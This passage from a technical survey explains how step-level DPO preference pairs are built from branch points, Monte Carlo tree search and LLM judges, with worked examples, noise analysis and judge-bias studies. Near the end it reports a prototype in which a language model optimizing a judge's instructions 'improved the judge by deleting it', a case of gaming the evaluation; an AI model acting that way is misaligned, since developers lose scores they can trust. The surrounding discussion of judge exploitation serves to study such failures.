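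Yuan and colleagues compared several placement rules directly. Their own detector flags a paragraph when the model's confidence is unusually low and has just changed sharply. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, then reads the next paragraph and confirms that it only goes over established ground again. From each confirmed point they sampled eight continuations and paired the shortest correct one with the original text. The alternatives used the same number of branch points per solution and the same training settings:

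| Branch points | AMC 2023 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 90.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 13,493 |
| Detector and judge | 91.6% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 7,364 |
| Random | 88.4% | 48.3% | 38.8% | 7,880 |
| Evenly spaced | 89.4% | 48.8% | 36.7% | 7,895 |
| Random, at the detector's typical positions | 89.7% | 50.0% | 35.8% | 7,576 |

Every rule shortened the solutions by about the same amount, so placement had little effect on length. The detector gave the best accuracy on all three tests, but the AIME sets are small and the reported spreads are around 4 to 6 points, so the ranking is weak evidence at most. The advantage may also come from the judge's check of the text rather than from the confidence signal, since the other rules had no such check.

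### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the results so far to decide where to sample next, whereas the rules above set the branch points from a finished solution. MCTS began in computer Go. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four phases: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. The search repeats these phases until its budget runs out.

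Selection starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node it takes the step with the highest value of a formula called UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

$$\text{UCT}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here *s* is the partial solution at the node and *a* is a candidate next step. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average score of the completions through that step, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the node, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has taken *a*. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The *Q* term favors steps whose completions have scored well, and the square root is larger for steps the search has taken less often.

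Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, used a variant called PUCT, which also takes account of how likely the policy is to write the step:

$$\text{PUCT}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The factor *p*(*a* | *s*) is the policy's probability for the step, with a penalty for length. At equal visit counts, a step with probability 0.6 gets six times the exploration bonus of one with probability 0.1. This suits preference data fairly well, because correcting a mistake that the policy almost never makes helps little.

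Expansion happens when selection reaches the edge of the tree. The policy samples a few candidate next steps, and the search adds them as new nodes. In the simulation phase, the policy continues from a new node to a final answer, which a verifier scores. Some searches skip this completion and use a model trained to estimate step values. The policy then generates less text, but Parascandolo and colleagues point out that such a model needs training data with labels for partial solutions.

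Backpropagation adds the score to the total of every node on the path back to the root and increases each node's visit count by one. A node's *Q* is its total divided by its visit count. Xie and colleagues used a more elaborate score. They gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, then added the policy's own confidence that the text so far is correct.

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey gives typical budgets of 16 to 128 simulations per problem and depths of 8 to 20 steps. This is practical when a solution takes a few hundred tokens. With the 13,500-token AIME solutions above, 64 completions of half that length would take about 430,000 tokens for one problem, compared with 108,000 for eight complete rollouts. Parascandolo and colleagues cite this kind of computational demand as the reason MCTS is hard to apply to long reasoning.

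### A small tree from root to pair

The ticket problem gives a tree small enough to follow by hand. The group buys five 12-dollar tickets with 10 dollars off the total, and the right answer is 50. Suppose that the policy proposes two first steps:

- A: "Five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 60 dollars."
- B: "With 10 dollars off, each ticket costs 2 dollars."

After A, it proposes two ways to continue:

- A1: "The discount applies once, so it is 10 dollars."
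- A2: "The discount applies to each ticket, so it is 50 dollars."

A completion scores 1 if it ends in 50 and 0 otherwise. The search uses UCT with *c* = 1 and tries every new step once before it compares them. The table gives each step's total score over its visits after each of eight iterations, and leaves out the nodes further down:

| Iteration | Path | Score | A | B | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
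| 1 | A | 1 | 1/1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1/1 | 0/1 | – | – |
| 3 | A, A1 | 1 | 2/2 | 0/1 | 1/1 | – |
| 4 | A, A2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| 5 | A, A1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0/1 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| 6 | A, A1 | 0 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 2/3 | 0/1 |
| 7 | B | 0 | 3/5 | 0/2 | 2/3 | 0/1 |
| 8 | A, A1 | 1 | 4/6 | 0/2 | 3/4 | 0/1 |

Iteration 7 shows the effect of the exploration term. After six iterations, A has an average of 0.6 and an exploration bonus of √(ln 6 / 5) ≈ 0.60, for a total of 1.20. B has an average of 0, but its single visit gives it a bonus of √(ln 6 / 1) ≈ 1.34. The search therefore tries B again, and the attempt fails. In iteration 8, A scores 1.22 and B scores 0.99, so the search returns to A.

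Once the search ends, each node with at least two children can give a sibling pair. At the root, A has a value of 0.67 and B a value of 0, so A is the chosen step and B the rejected one. At node A, A1 has a value of 0.75 and A2 a value of 0, so A1 is chosen and A2 rejected. The prompt for this second pair is the ticket problem followed by "Five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 60 dollars", and the two responses differ only in their interpretation of the discount.

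### The step-level DPO objective

To train on a sibling pair, a developer treats the shared partial solution *s* as part of the prompt. The DPO loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_c\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_c\mid x,s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_r\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_r\mid x,s)}\right)\right]$$

where *a_c* and *a_r* are the chosen and rejected continuations of *s*. *BranPO* (2026) gives the same form of loss for search agents, which gather information over many turns. Its argument for branching is that errors in such tasks concentrate near the end, so the branches can reuse a long and expensive beginning.

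The continuations can be single steps or can run all the way to the answer. Zhang et al. and Xie et al. train on single steps, which keeps the signal on the decision at the branch point. Yuan et al. and Chia et al. train on everything after the branch point, which spreads the signal over more text but lets a verifier check both continuations. With single steps, the accuracy of the label depends on how accurate the estimated step values are.

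The rule for choosing siblings also varies. Xie and colleagues pick one parent at each depth of the tree and pair its highest-value child with its lowest-value one, so a tree of depth *T* gives *T* pairs. They favor parents that have many visits and whose children's visit counts differ widely. Zhang and colleagues pair each step on the search's final path with each of its siblings. With ten candidates per step, this can give nine pairs at one node, including pairs whose two steps had the same score. *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) pairs any two siblings with different values, but uses the pairs to train a separate scorer for teams of language models.

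Step-level pairs can also be built without a tree. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Step-DPO, in which a stronger language model identifies good and bad steps.

Yuan and colleagues compared sibling pairs with pairs of whole solutions, using the same training settings for both. Each whole-solution pair consisted of the shortest and longest correct rollouts for a question. Both versions reached 54.2% on AIME 2024 and 40.4% on AIME 2025, but the whole-solution pairs shortened responses by 11% and 16%, while the sibling pairs shortened them by 45% on both tests. The sibling version also had eight fresh continuations at every branch point and up to three pairs per question instead of one, so some of the difference may come from additional sampling.

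### How noisy step values are

Step values estimated from a few completions are very unreliable. Suppose two sibling steps both have a true value of 0.5, and the search samples four completions from each. Their estimated values will differ by 0.5 or more 29% of the time. A developer who sees estimates of 0.75 and 0.25 would probably make the two steps a pair, although neither is better.

The problem gets worse with more siblings, because the usual rule pairs the one with the highest estimate with the one with the lowest. Among four equally good siblings with four completions each, those two estimates differ by at least 0.5 about 70% of the time.

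Sampling more completions is the most direct remedy. To see how much it helps, suppose that in one sibling pair out of ten the steps have true values of 0.75 and 0.25, and that in the other nine both steps are worth 0.5. The developer keeps every pair whose estimated values differ by 0.5 or more:

| Completions per node | Equal pairs kept by mistake | Pairs with a real difference kept | Share of the kept pairs with a real difference |
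|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 68% | 21% |
| 8 | 8% | 63% | 48% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 59% | 90% |

With four completions per node, about four out of five kept pairs are noise. With 16, nine out of ten show a real difference, but each node takes four times as many completions. These shares depend on real differences being rare. If half of all pairs had a real difference, noise would be much less of a problem with four completions.

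A stricter gap threshold needs no extra sampling but loses good pairs. If the developer with four completions raises the threshold to 0.75, only 7% of the equal pairs get through, but only 37% of the pairs with a real difference do too. In this example, the share of kept pairs with a real difference rises from 21% to 37%, well below the share with 16 completions.

Some developers also cap the number of pairs per tree. Yuan and colleagues keep at most three per question, and only those in which the chosen continuation saves at least 300 tokens. A cap stops questions with large trees from dominating the dataset. It also limits the number of false pairs that one lucky completion can create by raising the estimated value of every node on its path. Yuan and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest gaps, which is safer for token counts than for step values because token counts are exact, while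 the largest gaps between estimated values are often the ones that chance has exaggerated most.

With MCTS, the rejected step in a pair may be judged on very few completions, because the search soon stops visiting steps that look bad. In the ticket tree, A2 failed once and the search never returned to it.

Xie and colleagues use visit counts to soften doubtful labels. Their loss treats each label as wrong with probability

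$$\alpha=\frac{1}{N_c/N_r+1}$$

where *N_c* and *N_r* are the visit counts of the chosen and rejected steps. For A1 and A2, with four visits and one, α is 0.2, and the loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference for A1 reaches 80%. Beyond that point, training no longer pushes the two steps apart. This method of training with uncertain labels is known as conservative DPO. The formula does not really solve the problem of rarely visited steps, though. The pair of A and B has six visits and two, so its α is 0.25 and its label counts as less certain than the other, even though the evidence against B is stronger than the evidence against A2.

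Pairs of complete continuations are less exposed to this noise. Which sibling gets the credit can still depend on chance, but if a verifier has checked both answers, the model trains on a chosen continuation that is correct and a rejected one that is wrong.

### Two early results from 2024

MCTS-DPO (Xie and colleagues) and Chain of Preference Optimization (Zhang and colleagues) were among the first methods to turn search trees into DPO pairs. Both used 2023 models that wrote short solutions, so their scores are now of historical interest, but their designs still influence later work.

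Xie and colleagues started from Mistral-7B after fine-tuning on mathematics. They alternated between searching with the current policy and training on the new pairs. They also ran a version that sampled whole responses, with the same kinds of scoring and a comparable compute budget:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before DPO | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
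| Whole responses, updated policy | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
| Tree search, initial policy only | 79.9% | 31.9% | 70.8% | 68.5% |
| Tree search, updated policy | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% |

Most of the gain in mathematics came from training on the model's own attempts, regardless of their form. Tree search scored one point higher than whole responses on GSM8K and 0.7 points lower on MATH. It had a clear advantage only on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

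The paper's abstract gives higher figures for mathematics, 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH, but the search in that version could also use the reference solutions, so these figures do not measure the tree's own contribution. The difference shows how much label quality matters, since Xie and colleagues report that the reference solutions raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%.

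Zhang and colleagues did not use known answers. Their search sampled ten candidate steps at each point and kept the best five. The policy itself scored each candidate by classifying it several times as "likely" or "impossible" to help answer the question, and the search averaged the results. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral models on question answering, fact checking and arithmetic. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on average and by up to 9.7 points.

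They also fine-tuned the models on the search's final paths alone. With Llama-2-7B on the fact-checking test FEVER, this raised accuracy from 45.8% to 47.5%, while DPO on the sibling pairs raised it to 53.2%. The discarded branches therefore contained useful information. The DPO-trained model also did better than the search itself, which scored 47.3% and took about 2,090 seconds per question, compared with 37 seconds for the model.

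Chia and colleagues' results from the same year are harder to interpret. Their method beat the best alternative by up to 3.1 points on GSM8K and up to 0.9 points on MATH. The alternatives included DPO on whole solutions. But the branches may not explain the whole gain, because the loss also directly raises the probability of a complete correct solution, like the term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO.

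### Trees for long reasoning

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Widening The Distillation Bottleneck for Reasoning Models*, used MCTS to build long reasoning data from scratch. They defined steps by giving each node a fixed role. A node may break the task into parts, continue the reasoning, propose a hypothesis, restate the question, double-check the requirements, reflect on a possible mistake or give the answer. For most roles, a short opening phrase steers the model. A reflection, for instance, begins with a statement that something is wrong.

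The search uses a version of the UCT formula to choose which node to expand, and rules check the final answers. When an answer is wrong, the search adds a reflection and can return to an earlier node to try again. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the ordinary reasoning and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes the reflections, on the theory that a model asked to correct itself tends to repeat its own mistakes. Neither is a reasoning model, so the backtracking in the data comes from the tree search.

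Yin and colleagues used correct paths for fine-tuning. For DPO, they paired a correct path with the incorrect path from the same tree that shared the least text with it, because they found that heavy overlap can make DPO work worse. Many existing questions were too easy for the two large models and gave few or no incorrect paths, so trees also have the yield problem of random rollouts.

As fine-tuning data, the trees worked well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 47.0% to 51.4% on MATH and from 11.7% to 15.0% on AIME. The same base model trained on Sky-T1, a dataset distilled from an existing reasoning model, fell to 44.0% and 6.7%. DPO then undid much of the gain, and Yin and colleagues added one fix after another:

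| Training, each row adding to the one above | MATH | AIME | Blocksworld (planning) | Following English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct paths | 51.4% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 76.6% |
| Plain DPO | 41.8% | 8.3% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Shortest correct paths as chosen responses | 28.0% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 44.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 48.6% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 66.4% |
| Added fine-tuning loss | 48.6% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 78.9% |
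| Masked shared prefix | 51.0% | 8.0% | 12.6% | 77.2% |

After plain DPO, the model kept reasoning without ever giving an answer on 32% of the MATH problems, up from 5%, and on 94% of the planning problems. With all the fixes, it performed about as well as it had after fine-tuning. It was slightly better at following instructions in English and Chinese, slightly worse on MATH, and worse on AIME, although the seven-point drop there amounts to only about four of the 60 problems.

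The last fix, masking the shared prefix, should not change the DPO loss, because the prefix already cancels out of it. The score on MATH still rose from 48.6% to 51.0%. The mask may also have affected the added fine-tuning loss, or the gain may be ordinary variation between training runs.

The experiment supports using trees to generate solutions to imitate, but it provides no evidence that DPO on the tree's pairs improved mathematical performance. The pairs also came from two much larger models, so the rejected responses contained those models' mistakes rather than the ones the 8-billion-parameter model tends to make.

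### Assigned strategies instead of a tree

Structured sampling can also vary the instructions rather than split up the solutions. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) sample eight complete solutions per problem, prompting the model to use a different strategy for each. The strategies include working step by step, working backwards, using algebra, trying numbers and verifying along the way. The first round of generation takes about as much sampling as eight random rollouts, but the solutions take different approaches by design, whereas random rollouts may all use the same one.

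The training set had 450 problems from three collections of advanced mathematics. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored each of the 3,600 solutions between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. No strategy was always best. On calculus problems, working step by step was the most successful, coming first 25% of the time.

Training had two phases. The first paired the best solution to each problem with each of the other seven, which gave 3,150 pairs and taught the model which approach to take. For the second phase, the model repaired solutions that scored below 0.4, in up to five rounds. This phase used 2,680 pairs and was meant to teach better execution within one strategy, mainly by training the model to prefer a repaired solution to its original.

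The full method raised the DeepMath score of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 64.2% to 69.8%, compared with 65.3% for DPO with plain right-or-wrong labels and 66.8% for Step-DPO. On the other two collections, HARDMath2 and ProofNet, it gained 6.6 and 5.7 points.

Only some of this improvement can come from assigning strategies. After the first phase, which depends most directly on the strategies, the model scored 66.1% on DeepMath, a gain of 1.9 points, or about three of the 150 test problems. The other 3.7 points came with the second phase. The published statistics also fit poorly with the second phase's stated design. About three quarters of its pairs consisted of two original solutions, but each strategy had only one original solution per problem, so these pairs must have compared different strategies.

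The comparisons with ordinary DPO and Step-DPO change the labels or the pairing method, so they can't isolate the effect of the strategy prompts. Measuring that effect would require a run with eight ordinary rollouts per problem and the same judge, pairing rules and repairs.

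## Choosing the pairs with a language model as judge

A verifier is enough when a program can recognize a good response, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Developers usually use an LLM judge for questions that no program can reliably answer, such as which of two essays is better or whether a reply to a dangerous request would help someone do harm.

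A judge can be useful in mathematics too. Another solution to the ticket problem might read, "Five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 50 dollars, so the group pays 50 dollars." It gets the multiplication wrong and ignores the discount, but the two mistakes cancel out, so the answer is right. A verifier gives it the same score as the sound solution, so the two can't form a pair. A judge that reads the reasoning could rank the sound solution higher.

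Judges make mistakes that verifiers don't, so it makes sense to use a verifier for whatever it can check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends treating the judge's opinion as advice and leaving decisions to fixed checks. In mathematics, the verifier could identify the correct solutions, and the judge could then choose among them.

### Scoring one response, comparing two, or scoring steps

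In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one response at a time, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Ranking eight responses takes eight judgments, but many responses tie on such a short scale.

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses. It doesn't need a consistent scoring scale, but comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgments, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders. Tree search generally relies on pointwise scores, because it has to average the results of many completions.

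A judge's verdicts often differ between the two formats. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge the same answers in both formats, and each model's two sets of verdicts matched only 46% to 66% of the time. The same judge can therefore produce quite different preference pairs from the same responses, depending on the format.

A third format breaks the judgment into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response avoids commas or whether a program passes a certain test. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call this approach increasingly popular. The format shows the developer why a response scored well, and it needs neither a numerical scale nor a second response.

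A judge can also score individual steps. *PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses such scores to train vision-language models to recognize harmful requests. The model examines the question, describes the image, considers the two together, and then answers. During a tree search, GPT-4o scores the safety of each of these four stages.

These safety scores apply only to the node that received them. If the model describes an image correctly and then makes an unsafe decision, the decision does not lower the description's safety score. Helpfulness scores, which come from comparing each stage with a reference solution, move up the tree as usual. Li and colleagues then pair stages whose rewards differ by more than a set margin, provided that the better one also clears a minimum. The search produced 10,000 pairs. As published, the rule compares total rewards rather than averages, so a node may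 be preferred partly because it was visited more often.

### How often judges are right

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released between 2024 and March 2026. One of the tests was JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct labels in areas such as mathematics and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels about 96% of the time. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored the LLM-jp-4 data, agreed 85% of the time. The small Qwen 3 8B agreed only 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

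A judge that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, and second to last on JudgeBench. A judge's record on general conversation is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges mathematical reasoning.

Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

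$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is how often the two raters actually agree, and *p_e* is how often they would agree by luck alone. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. That can't be the whole explanation, because 85% agreement would then give a κ of 0.78. Their raw agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, so the judges may do much worse on pairs of nearly equal quality.

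Published preference datasets contain many doubtful labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of the pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the share of wrong labels may differ from 20% to 30%. When Djuhera and colleagues selected pairs using both the reward model's scores and ratings of prompt quality, the resulting mixture had 30% fewer pairs than the best of the five datasets and gave better results.

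### Position, length, style and self-preference

Some of a judge's mistakes are random, but others consistently favor a certain kind of response. The consistent mistakes matter more for DPO because the policy learns to produce the kind of response they favor, while random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50% when each pair appeared in both orders. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. Swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of the MT-Bench items and 17% of the harder JudgeBench items.

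The problem is worse when the responses are very similar. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of about equal length for each of 200 news articles. The judges had to pick a winner. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, 24% to 53% of the verdicts flipped when the summaries switched places. The judges usually favored the summary next to the article, so changing the layout could reverse the bias.

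Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. This is a concern for sibling pairs, which may differ in only one step.

Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, yet its test-retest reliability, a measure of how consistently a judge repeats its verdicts, was 0.992 out of 1.

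The evidence on whether judges favor longer responses is mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' first set of summaries, the longer one won 74% of the decided comparisons. After they imposed a length limit, the average difference between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original 74% may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdicts on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used a single set of instructions and warn against assuming that length bias is solved elsewhere.

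The effect of style on a judge's verdict is harder to quantify. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that formatting such as bullet points can dominate the verdict even when the content is the same. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. Neither paper measured how often these effects occur.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own responses or those of related models. Pombal and colleagues measured it on programming problems, where hidden tests show whether a program works. Looking only at tests that a program had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own programs and those of unrelated models. For eight of the 12 judges, the rate was clearly higher for their own programs. It was six times as high for gpt-oss-120b and 20 times as high for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were still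 97% correct, so the 20-fold difference is a ratio of two small error rates.

If a judge can't solve a problem, it will probably approve its own wrong answer because it can't recognize the error, not because it favors its own output. To separate these two causes, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing the judge's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on wrong answers from a similarly capable model.

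Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can also depend on whether bias is measured by scores or by rankings, and preference pairs depend on rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favorably than the other judges did. One judge gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

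The effect of self-preference on a preference dataset depends on where the responses come from. If the policy judges its own rollouts, a general bias toward its own writing raises all the scores and mostly cancels out. But if the policy fails to detect its own mistakes, a flawed response may score as well as a sound one. If only one response comes from the judge's own model family, the bias can directly determine which response is labeled as chosen.

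### Remedies

The usual remedy for position bias is to randomize the order of the two responses or to ask for a verdict in both orders. Suppose that position decides 30% of a judge's verdicts, and that the judge is right in 90% of the others. If the order is random, the position-driven verdicts are right half the time, so overall accuracy is 78%. Using both orders takes twice as many judgments, but if the developer discards the pairs with contradictory verdicts, 70% of the pairs remain and 90% of them have the right label.

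Letting the judge declare a tie also helps. When Zarei and colleagues gave a criterion-by-criterion judge a tie option and told it to reflect on each criterion before deciding, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. The developer can then discard the ties, though this leaves fewer pairs.

A developer can limit length differences within pairs by controlling the length of the responses or by filtering the pairs. Zarei and colleagues counted the words in each summary and had the model rewrite it until it was within 10% of the target. This method is less suitable for reasoning because a rewrite may change the steps. The LLM-jp-4 recipe instead drops pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, which leaves the policy's own text unchanged.

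Several judges can make up for one another's mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different model families. Voting was at least as accurate as the individual judges and reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it. Voting also can't remove a bias that all the judges share, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out. In that study, LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

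Training can also improve the judge. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples that varied the order, length and formatting of the answers without changing their meaning. They then rewarded it for giving matching verdicts in the pointwise and pairwise formats. Its agreement with human labels rose from 70% to 77%, and the match between formats rose from 61% to 66%, so about a third of its verdicts still depended on the format.

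*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two of these remedies to build a preference dataset for models that answer financial questions with data tools. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models and had them attempt a separate set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each attempt with a reference trajectory from a stronger model, with the two shown in random order. Cao and colleagues discarded ties and comparisons that the model's own attempt won.

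This filter removes many bad pairs, but it also makes the reference the chosen response in every pair. The policy can therefore lower the DPO loss by imitating any feature that consistently distinguishes the references from its own attempts, including style. Since the judge saw each pair in only one order, some references may also have won because of their position.

DPO on these pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score for answer quality from 1.93 to 2.71 on a scale of 1 to 5. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 2.52 to 2.35. Cao and colleagues think that the smaller model made too many poorly chosen tool calls and ran out of room before it could answer.

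### How much of the gap is noise

Even a judge without systematic biases makes the best and worst responses look further apart than they are. Suppose that the judge's score for a response is

$$X=Q+\varepsilon$$

where *Q* is the response's true quality and ε is random noise. Assume that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance σ², that *Q* has mean μ, and that the noise averages zero. A high score can then come from a good response or from a lucky judgment, and on average each accounts for half of the distance from the mean:

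$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid X]=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma^2}(X-\mu)=\mu+\frac{X-\mu}{2}$$

Applying this to the highest- and lowest-scoring of *N* responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best}}-Q_{\text{worst}}\mid X_1,\dots,X_N]=\frac{X_{\text{best}}-X_{\text{worst}}}{2}$$

Half of the apparent gap is therefore noise, whatever the value of *N*. Sampling more responses turns up better ones and worse ones, but it also turns up luckier and unluckier judgments, and both grow in the same proportion. With σ = 1, the average gaps are as follows:

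| Responses *N* | Apparent gap | True gap | Chance that a pair with this gap is in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 0.02% |

A larger *N* makes wrong labels rarer, because the true gap grows while the remaining uncertainty about each response stays the same. But if a developer requires a gap of at least 2 points in the judge's scores, a pair that just qualifies still has a true difference of only 1 point.

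Averaging *k* independent judgments of each response cuts the share of noise from one half to 1/(*k* + 1), so four judgments bring it down to 20%. Repeated judgments from the same model are rarely independent, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

The constant share also depends on the noise being normally distributed. Suppose 1% of responses have a feature that makes the judge overrate them enormously. With four responses per prompt, there is a 4% chance that at least one has the feature, and with 100 responses the chance is 63%. Sampling more responses then makes the judge's choice of the best one worse. The same can happen at the bottom of the ranking with responses that the judge badly underrates.

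### Why search is more exposed to judge errors

With random rollouts, the judge scores the responses only after the policy has written them. A scoring mistake can produce a bad pair, but it does not affect what the other responses contain. In a tree search guided by a judge, the scores also determine which partial solutions the policy continues. If the judge scores a good early step too low, the search expands other branches instead. The policy then never writes the solutions that would have followed from that step, so later filtering cannot recover them.

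These mistakes can add up. If a search keeps only the top-scoring step at each of five levels, and the judge identifies the best step 90% of the time, the search keeps the best step at all five levels only 59% of the time.

MCTS is less affected by the judge's errors, because it averages over many completions and sometimes returns to steps that looked bad. Averaging reduces random errors but leaves biases in place. Suppose two steps are equally good, but the judge overrates completions from the first by 0.2 points on average because their answers tend to sound more confident. After 100 completions from each step, their averages will still differ by about 0.2. The search will also tend to visit the first step more often, so the false difference will appear well supported.

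Siblings are also harder to judge than independent solutions. Two steps that both usually lead to good answers have similar true values, but the judge's scores are just as noisy. When the variance in true quality is a quarter of the noise variance, noise accounts for 80% of the variance in the apparent gap, compared with half when the two variances are equal.

A search also looks for high scores much more intensively than a handful of rollouts does, so it is more likely to find responses the judge overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an extreme case from a related setting. A language model repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings closer to human experts' ratings, keeping whichever version scored best. In an early prototype, the model "improved the judge by deleting it", and the judge then returned text without ratings.

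Search can still be a good choice when the scores are good. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that tree search can need fewer samples than picking the best of *N* independent attempts if the signal at each step is informative. Such a signal is difficult to get outside mathematics. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues name reward quality and compute as the two main obstacles to tree search. Human labels for single steps are expensive, and automated labeling has so far worked only in narrow domains such as mathematics.

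### STAIR: a tree search that judges its own answers

Safety is one area with no simple verifier. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used MCTS to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct to reason about whether a request is dangerous before answering it. They aimed to make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as part of a film script.

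The models first learned a fixed format from nearly 20,000 examples written by GPT-4o. Each response has several titled reasoning steps, followed by a final answer. These steps are the nodes of the search tree. A standard MCTS runs for 200 iterations per prompt and samples four candidate steps at each expansion.

The model itself rates the final answer of each completion. It gives a score from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and decides whether the answer is safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues rescale both ratings to run from −1 to 1, call them *H* and *S*, and combine them into a reward:

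$$R=S\cdot H+2S$$

They chose this formula because it has three properties. A safe answer always gets a higher reward than an unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, since a more helpful answer to a harmful request does more damage. And when every answer is safe, the reward is simply *H* + 2, so the search behaves like an ordinary search for helpful answers. The extreme cases are:

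| Final answer | *H* | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed help with a harmful request | 1 | −1 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Unsafe but useless answer | −1 | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Refusal | −1 | 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Safe and helpful answer | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

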